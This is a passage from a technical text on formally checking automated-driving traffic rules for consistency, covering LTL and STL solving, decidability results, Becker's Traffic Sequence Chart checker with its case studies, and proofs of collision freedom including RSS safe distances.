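Realizability depends on who controls which label. In each step the other agents choose their labels, and the ego then chooses its own, knowing only what has happened so far. Consider the rule that the ego's brake lights come on one step before the car ahead brakes:

$$\square(\text{lights}\Leftrightarrow X\,\text{car ahead brakes}).$$

For every behaviour of the car ahead, some sequence of light signals satisfies the formula. The ego vehicle still has no strategy for satisfying it, because it would need to predict what the car ahead will do.

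In a Büchi automaton, the right choice of next node may also depend on the future. For "eventually always in the right lane", the automaton can switch nodes at the moment from which the ego will stay there. A strategy can't depend on future states, so the program first has to build a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible next node for each state it reads. This can increase the size exponentially a second time. The automaton's nodes then become the positions of a game between the ego and everyone else.

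When all the rules are safety properties, the program solves the game backwards. It marks every position where the others can force an immediate violation. It then repeatedly marks positions from which they can force the game into a marked one, until it finds no more. The ego has a strategy from every position that remains unmarked.

In Becker's example, the ego vehicle is either below the limit or exactly at it. If it is below, another car can overtake immediately, so the program marks this position. If it is at the limit, it can hold its speed forever, so this position stays unmarked. An ego vehicle that starts at the limit can therefore keep two conflicting rules by avoiding the trigger of one of them. The four tests do not form a strict order, because a rule set can pass the last one and fail the one before it, so a thorough check needs both.

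The result changes if the speed limit can rise. An ego vehicle driving at the old limit is suddenly below the new one, perhaps while another car is overtaking. The program marks this position in its second round, and the ego vehicle has no strategy left.

Becker mentions another game-based definition, in which a rule set is consistent if the other agents have no strategy that forces a violation. In LTL games where both sides take turns and see everything, the two definitions agree because one side always has a winning strategy. They can differ if the ego sees only part of the traffic, because neither side may then have a winning strategy.

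### A fragment that is easier to solve

Many specifications fit a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) formula states that if certain assumptions about the others hold, then the ego meets certain guarantees. Both parts may contain conditions on the starting state, conditions on each step from one state to the next, and goals of the form □◇p, which must come true again and again. The part about repeated goals looks like this:

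$$(\square\Diamond p_1\wedge\dots\wedge\square\Diamond p_m)\;\Rightarrow\;(\square\Diamond q_1\wedge\dots\wedge\square\Diamond q_n).$$

A program can solve these games without the slow step of constructing a deterministic automaton. The solving time grows only polynomially with the number of game positions, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

Rules of the form □(p ⇒ ◇q) also fit with an extra label, "pending", which becomes true when p occurs and false when q does. The goal is then □◇¬pending. A deadline requires a counter, which multiplies the number of positions.

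A GR(1) formula is an implication, so a robot can satisfy it by making an assumption false. Suppose a warehouse robot must pass through a doorway infinitely often, assuming the doorway is free infinitely often. A robot that parks permanently in the doorway makes the assumption false and so satisfies the formula. The specification needs another guarantee, such as not stopping in the doorway, or an assumption that the robot cannot make false.

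### Checking STL up to a time bound

STL predicates contain arithmetic, so a program that checks STL rules for consistency has to find numerical signal values as well as determine which labels are true. Over unlimited time, it would have to find infinitely many values for each signal, and the laws of motion that connect these values can make the problem undecidable. Engineers therefore usually fix a time bound and a step length, which leaves finitely many unknown numbers. An SMT solver can then search for values that satisfy all the constraints.

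Suppose a car cuts in 28 m ahead of the ego and drives at a steady 25 m/s. The ego is travelling at 30 m/s and can react instantly. One rule gives it three seconds to restore a gap of at least one second's travel. Another forbids it to brake harder than 2 m/s². With steps of one second, v_k for the ego's speed, g_k for the gap and a_k for the acceleration, the constraints are

$$v_{k+1}=v_k+a_k,\qquad g_{k+1}=g_k+25-\tfrac12(v_k+v_{k+1}),\qquad a_k\ge-2,$$

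$$(g_0\ge v_0)\vee(g_1\ge v_1)\vee(g_2\ge v_2)\vee(g_3\ge v_3).$$

The last line is the deadline. The solver picks one of the four options and checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. If they don't, it tries another. Braking as hard as the rule allows gives the best chance of success, but it is not enough:

| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 28 m | 30 m |
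| 1 s | 28 m/s | 24 m | 28 m |
| 2 s | 26 m/s | 22 m | 26 m |
| 3 s | 24 m/s | 22 m | 24 m |

The solver reports that the rules contradict each other in this situation. They would be consistent with a deadline of four seconds, because by then the gap would be 24 m and the ego vehicle would need only 22 m.

Whether a rule set is satisfiable can depend on which quantities the solver may choose. If the other car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the solver finds a trace in which that car pulls away and the gap is long enough after two seconds. The original three-second rule then counts as satisfiable, although the ego relies on the other driver to accelerate.

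The trace must be long enough to evaluate the formula. For □_[0,10](cut-in ⇒ ◇_[0,3] safe), it must cover 13 seconds, because a cut-in at 10 seconds still allows three more seconds for recovery. The result does not apply to cut-ins after the first 10 seconds. Checking only at fixed time steps can miss violations that occur between steps.

One method avoids both limits for metric temporal logics, whose predicates are labels. In *A Tool for Deciding the Satisfiability of Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, Bersani, Rossi and San Pietro translate the formulas into a version of LTL with clocks, and then into a problem for an SMT solver. Their procedure is complete, so it can also prove that no trace of any length satisfies a formula.

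### What programs can and cannot decide

A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer for every formula. It is semi-decidable if a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The other entries in the table describe the worst case, and many practical formulas take much less time.

| Logic and question | Result | Worst case as the formula grows |
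|---|---|---|
| RCC-8, satisfiability | NP-complete | Quick to check a proposed solution, but known methods may need exponential time to find one |
| LTL, satisfiability | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory; known methods may need exponential time |
| LTL over RCC-8 relations, satisfiability | PSPACE-complete | The same as for LTL |
| LTL, realizability (synthesis) | 2EXPTIME-complete | Doubly exponential time |
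| MITL over dense time, satisfiability | EXPSPACE-complete | Exponential memory |
| MTL over dense time, satisfiability | Undecidable | No general method |
| MLSL, satisfiability | Undecidable | No general method |
| MLSL with a finite set of cars, satisfiability | Decidable | Depends on the method |

"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Doubly exponential growth is extreme: 2^(2^5) is already more than four billion.

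Checking RCC-8 rules for consistency takes only polynomial time if the rule writer specifies the exact relation between every two regions. Suppose a pedestrian crossing lies inside a junction, and the ego partly overlaps the crossing. The ego must then also overlap the junction or lie inside it, so a rule that requires it to stay clear of the junction contradicts these facts. For LTL over RCC-8, a program combines this kind of check with the search for an accepting path. The result in the table applies when the temporal operators act only on whole relations.

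MTL is undecidable because it can express exact delays. The formula □(p ⇒ ◇_[1,1] p) requires every event p to occur again exactly one second later. In dense time, any number of events fit into one second, so the events in one second can represent a computer's memory. Formulas with exact delays can require the next second to repeat this memory, and other formulas can require the changes that the computer's program makes. An algorithm that decided whether such formulas are satisfiable could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do.

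Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without exact delays. It allows ◇_[0,3] but not ◇_[3,3], so it can still express the deadline in the cut-in rule. MTL also becomes decidable if all its intervals have finite length, or if time advances in fixed steps. MTL without past operators is decidable on finite traces with real-valued time stamps too, but the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials.

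### A computer made of parked reservations

The proof that MLSL with lengths is undecidable uses a similar trick, in space rather than time. Linker and Hilscher represent a two-counter machine as a pattern of cars on a road. The machine has finitely many control states and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, or subtract one if the counter is not zero, and then set the next control state. No program can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

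One stretch of road represents one moment in the machine's run. It has five sections of equal length: a marker, the first counter, a separator, the second counter and another separator. The number of separate reservations in a counter's section is the value of that counter. The lane represents the control state. If each section is 100 m long and the machine adds one to the first counter twice, the road looks like this:

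| Stretch of road | Lane | Reservations in the first counter's section |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 m | 0 | None |
| 500 to 1,000 m | 1 | One, between 600 and 700 m |
| 1,000 to 1,500 m | 2 | Two, between 1,100 and 1,200 m |

MLSL formulas can require each reservation to appear again exactly 500 m further along, in the lane for the next control state. Other formulas add or remove a reservation, depending on the instruction. A final condition requires a claim somewhere in the lane for the halting state. The combined formula is satisfiable if and only if the machine halts.

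A car can reserve only one stretch per lane, so the counters need more cars as their values grow, and the proof therefore depends on an unlimited supply of cars. The proof also depends on exact distances, but MLSL remains undecidable without any length measurements, and also if lengths only have to be approximately right.

### Limiting the number of cars

Limiting the formula to a finite set of cars makes MLSL decidable. "There is a car c" then becomes an "or" over the cars in the set, and each chop becomes a question about whether a suitable cutting point exists. In the earlier example with three lanes, the ego claims lane 1 from 14 to 27 and car B reserves it from 3.5 to 15. The two overlap because

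$$\max(14,\,3.5)<\min(27,\,15).$$

Unknown positions become variables, and the formula is then a statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide whether each such statement is true.

*Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (Ody, 2017) uses the same translation to check recorded traffic. The program treats time as another variable and checks whether an MLSL formula is true at every moment of the recording, including those between recorded actions. It can also check whether the formula would stay true if the recorded positions and times were slightly wrong. This requires positions and braking distances to be polynomials, which they are when acceleration is constant between actions.

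A rule writer can set the limit with a scope, which lists the cars that a formula or part of it refers to. The timed logic that Bischopink uses builds on this decidable version of MLSL. The logic for the time limits is also decidable on its own, but so far the combination is only known to be at least semi-decidable. One difficulty is that the cars must be physically able to move as the formula requires. Bischopink solves part of this with an algorithm that checks whether a car can reach the required distances by changing its acceleration.

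Scopes also affect the meaning of "free". If the scope contains only cars B and C, a lane occupied by car D counts as free, which could be dangerous on a real road. In 2015, Fränzle, Hansen and Ody addressed this problem for a car that can observe only a limited number of others. They proved that a program can decide whether observing a given number of cars is enough to determine an MLSL formula's truth safely. If it is, their procedure computes the truth value. Observing one car can be enough to establish that the ego's reservation overlaps with another, but establishing that a lane is free requires information about every car that might be in it.

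### Consistent rules can still be wrong

None of these checks shows that the rules are the right ones. Loosening a rule's consequence or deleting a rule makes the set easier to satisfy, so it never makes a consistent set inconsistent. If someone types a safe distance of 5.75 m instead of 57.5 m, the checks will not catch the mistake. Becker therefore distinguishes consistency from completeness, which engineers can usually judge only relative to something else, such as the hazards identified in a risk analysis.

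A check also covers only the properties that someone has written down. For instance, the original lane-change controller that Schwammberger examined passed its collision check even though two cars could block each other forever.

A contradiction can be resolved in more than one way. Becker's two rules become consistent if the duty to accelerate does not apply while another car is overtaking. They also become consistent if the ban on accelerating does not apply below the speed limit, but then the ego vehicle would speed up beside a car that is trying to pass it. Both repairs pass all four tests, so choosing between them requires knowledge of traffic law and of what makes overtaking dangerous.

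## Searching a rule set for contradictions

In a doctoral thesis defended at the University of Oldenburg in October 2025, Becker describes a program that searches sets of Traffic Sequence Charts for contradictions. Becker tested it on German traffic rules and a United Nations regulation. Most of the contradictions it found came from mistakes in formalising the rules, but some involved no mistake.

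### Rules drawn as pictures

A Traffic Sequence Chart consists of pictures of a road seen from above. Each picture, called a spatial view, is a condition that must be true throughout some period. The positions of the symbols are strict, so if two cars' front bumpers are level in the picture, they must be exactly level on the road. An engineer can loosen this by drawing a "somewhere" box, which allows the car inside it to be anywhere within the box's borders. A "nowhere" box means that no such car is within its borders. Labels add numbers, such as a distance of at least 50 m.

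Engineers join these views with "and", "or", "not" and sequence. In a sequence, each view starts when the previous one ends. Hourglass symbols limit how long a part of the chart may last, and "time pins" synchronise events in parallel parts. A list called the bulletin board names the objects that stay the same throughout. Without it, the black cars in the first and second views could be different cars.

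A rule has three parts, shown here for one of Becker's examples:

| Part | Period | Overtaking rule |
|---|---|---|
| History | Up to now | The ego is in the right lane, less than 50 m behind a slower car. |
| Future | From now on | The other car stays in the right lane and does not accelerate for at least 40 seconds. |
| Consequence | The same period as the future | The ego moves left and speeds up, passes, and moves back once it is 50 m ahead. |

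History and future together form the trigger. For all times b < m < e, the rule is

$$\text{history on }[b,m)\;\wedge\;\text{future on }[m,e)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{consequence on }[m,e).$$

The ego has 40 seconds for the manoeuvre, although the hourglass is labelled "at least 40 seconds", because the rule applies to every future that is long enough, including one of exactly 40 seconds. The ego must therefore be back in the right lane by then. If the other car accelerates after 20 seconds, the trigger never occurred, so the ego does not have to finish overtaking.

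### From ideal definitions to ones a program can check

Becker defines two ideal forms of consistency and a weaker, decidable version of each:

| Definition | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Existential consistency | One chart | Some trace contains the trigger and satisfies the rule from beginning to end. |
| Weak existential consistency | One chart | Some trace contains the trigger once, with the consequence during its future. |
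| Strong existential consistency | A set | Every chart is existentially consistent, and any triggers that can occur at given times can also do so on a trace that satisfies their rules. |
| Partial consistency | A set | Every chart is weakly existentially consistent. Whenever the triggers of several rules can overlap in a certain pattern, they can also do so with all the consequences added. |

The weak test for one chart covers a single occurrence of the trigger. Suppose a rule requires the ego to gain 1 m/s every second. A car can do this once, so the rule passes the weak test, but it fails the ideal test because no car can accelerate forever.

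Existential consistency implies weak existential consistency, and strong existential consistency implies partial consistency. A rule set that fails the partial test therefore also fails the strong one, so the partial test never raises a false alarm about strong existential consistency. Becker chose the weaker tests because specifications are usually incomplete during development, when false warnings do more harm than a missing proof of consistency.

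Two rules can pass the partial test and still contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires the ego vehicle to accelerate at 1 m/s² or more while an ambulance is behind it, and another requires it to stay below 20 m/s in roadworks. The ego can obey both for a few seconds but not for half a minute, because it would gain at least 30 m/s. The rules pass the partial test because it requires only one overlap in which the ego can obey both. The strong test detects the contradiction because it covers overlaps of every possible length.

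Adding a rule to the set never removes a contradiction, so engineers can keep earlier findings as the specification grows. Those findings may not hold once they refine the model of the road and the cars. A more detailed model can remove a contradiction by excluding the situation in which the rules conflict, or create one by excluding the only manoeuvre that satisfied both rules.

### Checking one combination of rules

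For each combination of rules, the program chooses one as the primary rule and requires the others' futures to begin no later than the primary rule's future and end no earlier. It must try every rule in the combination as the primary one because futures can have limited lengths. For example, a future that lasts at most two seconds cannot contain one that lasts at least 40 seconds.

With n rules there are n choices for the primary rule, and each of the other n − 1 rules is either included or not. This gives

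$$n\cdot 2^{\,n-1}$$

cases, including those with a single rule. Three rules give 12 cases, eight give 1,024, and each further rule slightly more than doubles the number.

The program starts with single rules and moves on to larger combinations. For each combination of two or more rules, it takes these steps:

1. Skip the case if a smaller combination within it is already contradictory, or if the program has already ruled out that its triggers can coincide.
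2. Search for a trace on which all the triggers overlap, using a loose description of how cars move. If there is none, skip the case.
3. Add the consequences and search again with the loose description. If there is a trace, the program has found no contradiction and moves on.
4. If there is none, search for a trace with only the triggers, this time using a strict description of movement. If there is one, report a contradiction. Otherwise leave the case undecided.

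One rule requires the ego vehicle to accelerate when it is below the speed limit, and the other forbids it from accelerating while it is being overtaken. The third step fails for this pair because no acceleration satisfies both consequences. The fourth step requires only a realistic drive in which another car overtakes an ego vehicle travelling below the speed limit.

When the program combines charts, it treats objects with the same name and type as the same object. If one engineer calls the ego's lane "Lane" and another calls it "MidLane", the program may treat them as two lanes and miss a contradiction.

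### Two descriptions of movement

An SMT solver cannot search every path a real car could take, so Becker approximates the possible movements from two sides. This ensures that the approximations do not cause any reported contradiction.

The loose description contains only facts that are true of every car in the model. In the case studies, a car is between 4.1 and 4.6 m long, drives at no more than 160 km/h and cannot jump from one position to another. The description does not connect a car's speed to the distance it covers, so a car could move 500 m in one second. If the solver finds no trace even for such cars, none exists for real ones. The solver needs only as many steps as there can be changes in the combined charts, and each step may have any length.

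The strict description uses the single-track model, a simple model of steering that treats a car like a bicycle. With position (x, y), speed v, heading θ, steering angle δ and distance L between the axles, it is

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L},\qquad |v\,\dot\theta|\le 0.4\,g.$$

The last condition limits sideways acceleration to 0.4 g, so a car travelling at 30 m/s can change its heading by at most about 7.5° per second.

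Because the solver handles linear inequalities, and sine and cosine are not linear, the program restricts the heading to a few ranges chosen in advance and replaces speed, acceleration and the car's outline with safe upper and lower bounds for each range. It describes each section of the path as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that stays within the area spanned by a few control points. If these points satisfy a linear inequality, so does the whole curve, including between time steps. Any solution the solver finds is therefore a path the modelled car can drive.

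The two descriptions serve different purposes:

| Question | Description | Answer that the program relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Can the triggers coincide? | Strict | Yes, with a trace as evidence |
| Can the consequences be added? | Loose | No |

Both approximations can make the program miss a contradiction. The loose one allows impossible manoeuvres, so the program would not detect that two rules together require a car travelling at 30 m/s to stop within a metre. The strict one can miss cases where the rules' triggers do overlap. In the case studies it covered ten one-second steps and headings within 10° of the road's direction, which suits motorways but not junctions. Swapping the two approximations would make the program report more contradictions, but many would probably be spurious.

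The strict search also takes much longer as the number of cars grows. In a test where cars in a row overtook each other until their order was reversed, the search took about one second for three cars and 244 seconds for six. The program therefore uses the strict search only in the last step.

### Which pictures are to blame

A single chart can contain a dozen views, so a list of contradictory charts does not explain the problem. The program therefore looks for a minimal conflicting set of views. These views contradict each other even if all other views are blank, and removing any one of them ends the contradiction.

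To find a minimal contradictory set of views, the program gives every view a switch in the solver's input and turns the views off one at a time. If the remaining views are satisfiable, the view just turned off is necessary and stays in the set. If they still contradict each other, the program discards that view, along with any others that the solver did not need for its proof. In the speed-limit example, the two views that remain are "accelerate" and "do not accelerate". The picture of the overtaking car explains why both apply, but it is not in the final set.

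Becker found these sets very helpful for understanding the results of the three case studies:

| Rule set | Charts | Cases | Cases skipped | Contradictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German overtaking rules | 8 | 1,024 | 897 | 6 single charts | 32 seconds |
| German rules from Esterle's work | 9 | 2,304 | 1,841 | 4 pairs | About 4 minutes |
| UN Regulation 157, first version | 23 | About 96.5 million | 99.79% | 3 single charts, 46 pairs, 10 triples | About 4 hours or up to 24 |

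The thesis gives both times for the third study, which ran on a server with up to 50 solvers in parallel. The number of skipped cases matters more than the solver's speed. In that study, the program could skip every combination of 14 or more charts, and only about 200,000 cases passed the check.

### Overtaking: pictures that do not connect

A student employee drew the eight overtaking charts in 2019, before there was software for the notation. Six of them were contradictory because each contained at least one sequence in which no car could get from one view to the next. A typical mistake of this kind is leaving out an intermediate view, so that a car is in the right lane in one view and entirely in the left lane in the next.

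After these corrections, the program found no contradictions between the rules, which all concern the same manoeuvre and come from the same section of the law. The study shows that the program detects drawing mistakes, but gives no example of two conflicting rules.

### Keeping right and changing lanes

The second study used nine rules from Esterle and co-authors' LTL formulas, redrawn as charts for a two-lane motorway with up to three cars. The program detected a contradiction between "keep to the right-most lane" and the rule for safe lane changes, because any lane change takes the ego vehicle out of that lane.

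In their legal analysis, Esterle and colleagues listed three exceptions to keeping right: dense traffic, roads other than motorways in built-up areas, and roads with three or more lanes. None of these can occur in Becker's model, so the chart requires the ego to be in the right-most lane at all times. Restoring the three exceptions would not solve the problem on a quiet two-lane motorway, where the rule needs a further exception for overtaking a slower vehicle.

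The other three pairs all involve the ban on passing on the right. Its trigger is that the ego passes another car on the right, and its consequence is that the ego is on an acceleration lane. In the LTL version, a driver who never passes on the right satisfies the rule vacuously, as intended. The program, however, checks whether the ego can obey the rules once the trigger has occurred. The ego cannot do so if another rule keeps it in the right-most driving lane, because the acceleration lane lies beyond that lane. Becker regards the chart as malformed, because a trigger should describe a situation rather than the forbidden act. Anyone translating existing formulas into charts will have to rewrite such prohibitions first.

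A more serious flaw was that cars collided in some of the traces that the strict search produced as evidence. This happened especially in the zipper merge, where the charts specify few positions and nothing else in the search prevents two cars from overlapping. A contradiction that depends on such a trace might never arise on a real road. "No collisions" has to be a condition in every case, which Becker proposes as an extension. Adding it as another rule would not help, because the program would still examine combinations without it.

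### Two versions of a United Nations regulation

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane. The version used here allows speeds of up to 60 km/h. Two bachelor's students independently turned 23 of its requirements into charts. Becker gave the students a naming convention for common objects but did not review the charts before the analysis. The first student tried to cover every special case, while the second drew only what the text explicitly mentions.

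Three of the first student's charts contradicted themselves. One had incompatible time limits. The other two failed because of the convention that a view must be true from its first instant up to, but not including, its last. One of these charts required another car's acceleration to be at least zero in one view and below zero in the next. The acceleration would have to be negative at the instant of the change after being at least zero at every earlier moment, which is impossible for a continuous quantity. In the other, a car goes from a speed of exactly zero to a speed above zero, as real cars do whenever they drive off. Becker suggests that a future version of the notation could require views to be true almost everywhere instead of at every instant, which would remove contradictions of this kind.

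Many of the contradictory pairs revealed real faults in the charts:

- The chart for following distances has a separate case for each range of speeds, but the slowest range starts at 2 m/s. A car at a standstill fits none of them, so the chart contradicts the requirement to stop behind a stationary vehicle.
- One chart requires the car to keep decelerating during an emergency stop, even after it has come to rest. Another requires it to brake to a standstill.
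- Some triggers leave out conditions that the requirement needs, and in some charts the student had put these conditions in the consequence.
- Charts for normal driving do not exclude emergencies, so they contradict the charts for emergency braking. The written requirements often leave such priorities implicit.

The first three faults arose when the student turned the text into charts, so they are not evidence that the regulation contradicts itself. The fourth points to something the text itself may leave unclear. Becker does not explain what caused the ten contradictory triples.

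### When a contradiction is not a fault

Many other pairs involved a change of mode. For example, one rule switches the lane keeping system off at the end of an emergency stop, and another requires the system to keep the car in its lane while the system is on. Both triggers can begin together, but the first rule's consequence switches the system off and the second rule's future requires it to stay on. The program therefore reports a contradiction, although a car can obey both rules by keeping its lane until the system switches off.

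The second student's charts show this problem more clearly. Four of them contradicted themselves, for example because a label and a picture disagreed about the hazard lights. The program, which in this version did not check combinations larger than pairs, also reported 25 contradictory pairs, all of them mode changes. These pairs also violate strong existential consistency, so the proof that the program raises no false alarms is still correct, but the definition is too strict for rules that switch each other off.

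An earlier method by Becker, for requirements written with fixed sentence patterns, avoids this by raising no alarm when any rule cannot be triggered while the others' consequences are in force. Adding the same check to the charts without further conditions would hide the contradiction between keeping right and changing lanes, since a car that always keeps right never triggers the lane-change rule. Becker therefore suggests treating rules without a trigger differently. If such a rule prevents another from ever applying, the specification probably has a fault. An engineer may, however, accept two rules that both have triggers but cannot apply at the same time.

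### Contradictions in the law itself

Comparing the formal rules with their source also helps, since so many of these faults arose during formalisation. According to Becker, Wan and colleagues do this for traffic rules using natural language processing and a formal vocabulary of the domain. Other tools treat scenario-based requirements for machines as a game against the environment, whereas Becker's solver may assume that the other cars cooperate.

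Reading the law itself can reveal contradictions that neither program would find in a faulty formalisation. Esterle and colleagues compared the German rules for merging traffic without using a solver. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge in turn. The law does not make the second rule an exception to the first. A driver who wants to merge may not force their way in, and courts often divide the blame after an accident.

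Becker's nine charts include the zipper merge but not the right of way, so the program could not have found this conflict. Adding a right-of-way chart might not have been enough. The driver in the continuing lane has to let the other car in, and the merging driver has to give way. Each driver can obey, but if both do, they both wait. The program combines the charts from the viewpoint of a single ego vehicle. To find such a deadlock, it would need each rule from every driver's viewpoint, which would greatly increase the number of cases.

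## Proving that agents who follow the rules do not collide

Consistent rules can still allow collisions, for example if the safe distance is too short. Test drives alone can hardly rule this out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect society to accept automated cars only if fatal accidents fall to about one per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. A fleet with exactly that accident rate would have about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours (30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour) without a fatal accident, and any change to the planning software would require repeating the test. A proof covers every behaviour that the model allows, including those that never occurred in testing.

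### Invariants

Most of these proofs rely on an invariant, a property that is true in the first state and that every permitted step preserves. It is then true in every state the system can reach, by induction on the number of steps. The invariant also has to rule out collisions.

"No two cars touch" is too weak to be an invariant. An ego driving at 30 m/s, 1 m behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, is not touching it. They will collide within a quarter of a second, even if the ego immediately brakes at 5 m/s². The proof needs a stronger property that leaves room for braking. In MLSL, this property is that no two reservations overlap:

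$$\text{Safe}\equiv\forall c,d:\ c\neq d\Rightarrow\neg\langle re(c)\wedge re(d)\rangle.$$

### The lane-change theorem

Hilscher and colleagues prove that Safe is true in every reachable traffic snapshot under three assumptions:

- **A1.** The first snapshot is safe.
- **A2.** Every car has a distance controller that keeps Safe true while time passes and when cars change their acceleration.
- **A3.** Every car uses the lane-change controller, which turns a claim into a reservation only if the claim overlaps with no other car's claim or reservation.

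The model has six kinds of step, and only one of them needs a real argument:

| Step | Why reservations stay disjoint |
|---|---|
| Time passes. | A2 |
| A car changes its acceleration. | A2 |
| A car makes a claim. | No reservation changes. |
| A car withdraws a claim. | No reservation changes. |
| A car gives up one of its two lanes. | Its reservation only gets smaller. |
| A car turns its claim into a reservation. | See below. |

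Let the ego be the car that takes the last step. Just before it does so, the controller's check guarantees that its claim overlaps with no other reservation:

$$\neg\exists c:\ c\neq\text{ego}\wedge\langle cl(\text{ego})\wedge re(c)\rangle.$$

The induction hypothesis is that all snapshots so far have been safe, so the ego's existing reservation does not overlap with any other either:

$$\neg\exists c:\ c\neq\text{ego}\wedge\langle re(\text{ego})\wedge re(c)\rangle.$$

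Because "somewhere" distributes over "or", the two statements combine into one:

$$\neg\exists c:\ c\neq\text{ego}\wedge\langle(cl(\text{ego})\vee re(\text{ego}))\wedge re(c)\rangle.$$

By the Reservation Lemma, the ego's new reservation covers exactly the space it had claimed or reserved before the step. After the step, "cl(ego) ∨ re(ego)" in the formula therefore becomes "re(ego)", which means that the ego's new reservation overlaps with no other.

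The argument compares only two cars at a time, so it works for any number of cars. For the version in which cars perceive only each other's physical size, Hilscher and colleagues add the assumption about the horizon. The ego may then rely on a helper's "yes", because the helper has checked its own full reservation against the ego's claim. Cars further back cannot reach the claim either, because their reservations do not overlap with the helper's and so end behind the helper.

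### What the distance controller has to do

The theorem proves that lane changes are safe, but it relies on A2, the assumption that cars never run into the car ahead. Damm, Hungar and Olderog published a proof method in 2006 that can verify a distance controller, but it is not clear how to extend it to arbitrarily many cars.

For an idealised car, A2 is easy to justify. Suppose a car at position x reacts instantly and its reservation reaches to x + v²/(2b). While it brakes at rate b, the front end of the reservation moves at

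$$v+\frac{v}{b}\cdot(-b)=0.$$

The front end stands still and the car ahead never reverses, so the two reservations cannot start to overlap.

This no longer works when cars take time to react. Suppose the ego is driving at 30 m/s with a reaction time of one second, and a car travelling at 25 m/s moves into the lane 1 m beyond the ego's reservation. During that second, the ego's reservation moves forward 30 m and the other car only 25 m, so the reservations overlap by 4 m. The cars are still more than 100 m apart and will not crash, but A2 is false. To restore A2, the lane-change check would have to require a larger gap behind the ego's claim.

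### Proofs inside the logic

The original proof mixes MLSL formulas with ordinary mathematical argument. Linker and Hilscher provide a proof system for EMLSL, whose dynamic operators can describe the steps themselves. Each line of a proof consists of a formula and a label for the situation where it is true. They prove that the system is sound, meaning it derives only true conclusions, and use it to formally prove the Reservation Lemma, which informally means that no car changes lanes without signalling first.

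They also prove the simpler invariant that the steps preserve the basic conditions on a snapshot. For example, a car never reserves more than two lanes, and a car that reserves two cannot also hold a claim. Satisfiability in EMLSL is undecidable, so a person may have to find a proof, even though checking it is routine.

*Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL* (Linker, 2018) translates a related logic into the language of the Isabelle proof checker, so that Isabelle can check every step of the safety argument. This works both for a first, restrictive definition of the sensors and for a relaxed one, which needs the adapted controller rules mentioned earlier.

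### Safe controllers that block each other

A controller that never changes lanes would also keep all reservations disjoint, so the safety theorem does not show that cars make progress. The model that Schwammberger checked with UPPAAL has no deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen. As described earlier, though, its cars A and B could keep claiming the same space and withdrawing forever. This is a livelock, in which steps keep happening without progress.

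The cause is that the controller checks the ego's claim against other claims as well as other reservations, although the safety proof uses only the check against reservations. In the model, steps happen one at a time and every car sees each one immediately, so without the check against claims, A or B would reserve the space first and the other would withdraw. On a real road this check is useful, because two cars could reserve the same space before either had received the other's message. Schwammberger's repair keeps the check and adds random waiting times.

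The UPPAAL results also show why a general proof is worth the effort. Checking time rose by only about 50 milliseconds per additional lane, and up to 16 lanes caused no difficulty. But each additional car multiplied the time, and five cars were too many for one of the progress checks. The handwritten proof covers any number of cars, though it establishes only safety.

### The RSS distance

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the company Mobileye, includes the reaction time in the rule itself. An RSS rule has two parts: a condition that a car can check at any moment, and a "proper response" that it must carry out when the condition is about to fail. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap is larger than

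$$d_{\min}=\max\Big(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big).$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes up to ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a_acc during that time, and then brakes at b_min or more. The front car never brakes harder than b_max.

This is the running example's safe-distance formula with one addition. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout the response time. It travels the distance given by the first two terms, then has to brake from the higher speed v_r + a_acc ρ.

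This calculation considers only where the cars stop, so the proof must also exclude a collision on the way. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, does this by distinguishing four patterns of the two speeds. All four depend on the assumption that b_min is smaller than b_max. The front car then loses speed faster than the rear car while it is moving, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink it never grows again, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car brakes harder than b_min, it is further back at every moment than in the worst case, so it is still safe.

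Hasuo quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for comfortable braking and 8 m/s² for emergency braking. For an ego at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s, this gives

$$9+0.09+117.05-39.06\approx87.1\text{ m}.$$

The result depends strongly on the assumptions:

| Change to the sample values | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 87.1 m |
| The car ahead may brake at 10 m/s². | 94.9 m |
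| The ego needs a full second to respond. | 119.9 m |
| The car ahead may stop instantly. | 126.1 m |

The last row corresponds to MLSL's disjoint reservations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that assuming unlimited braking would prevent normal traffic flow, and that regulators should set the values.

When two cars approach each other head-on, both have to brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. If both drive at 25 m/s, respond as above, and then brake at 3 and 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 206 m.

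### From one response to a whole drive

The formula shows that a single braking manoeuvre is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole drive by induction. They call a situation dangerous if the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The ego starts to drive only when the situation is not dangerous, and no collision can happen until the situation becomes dangerous. When it does, the ego carries out the proper response, and the formula guarantees that the ego does not hit the car ahead before it has either regained a safe gap or stopped. If it has stopped, it must not drive off until the gap is safe. In either case, the next part of the drive starts in a situation that is not dangerous.

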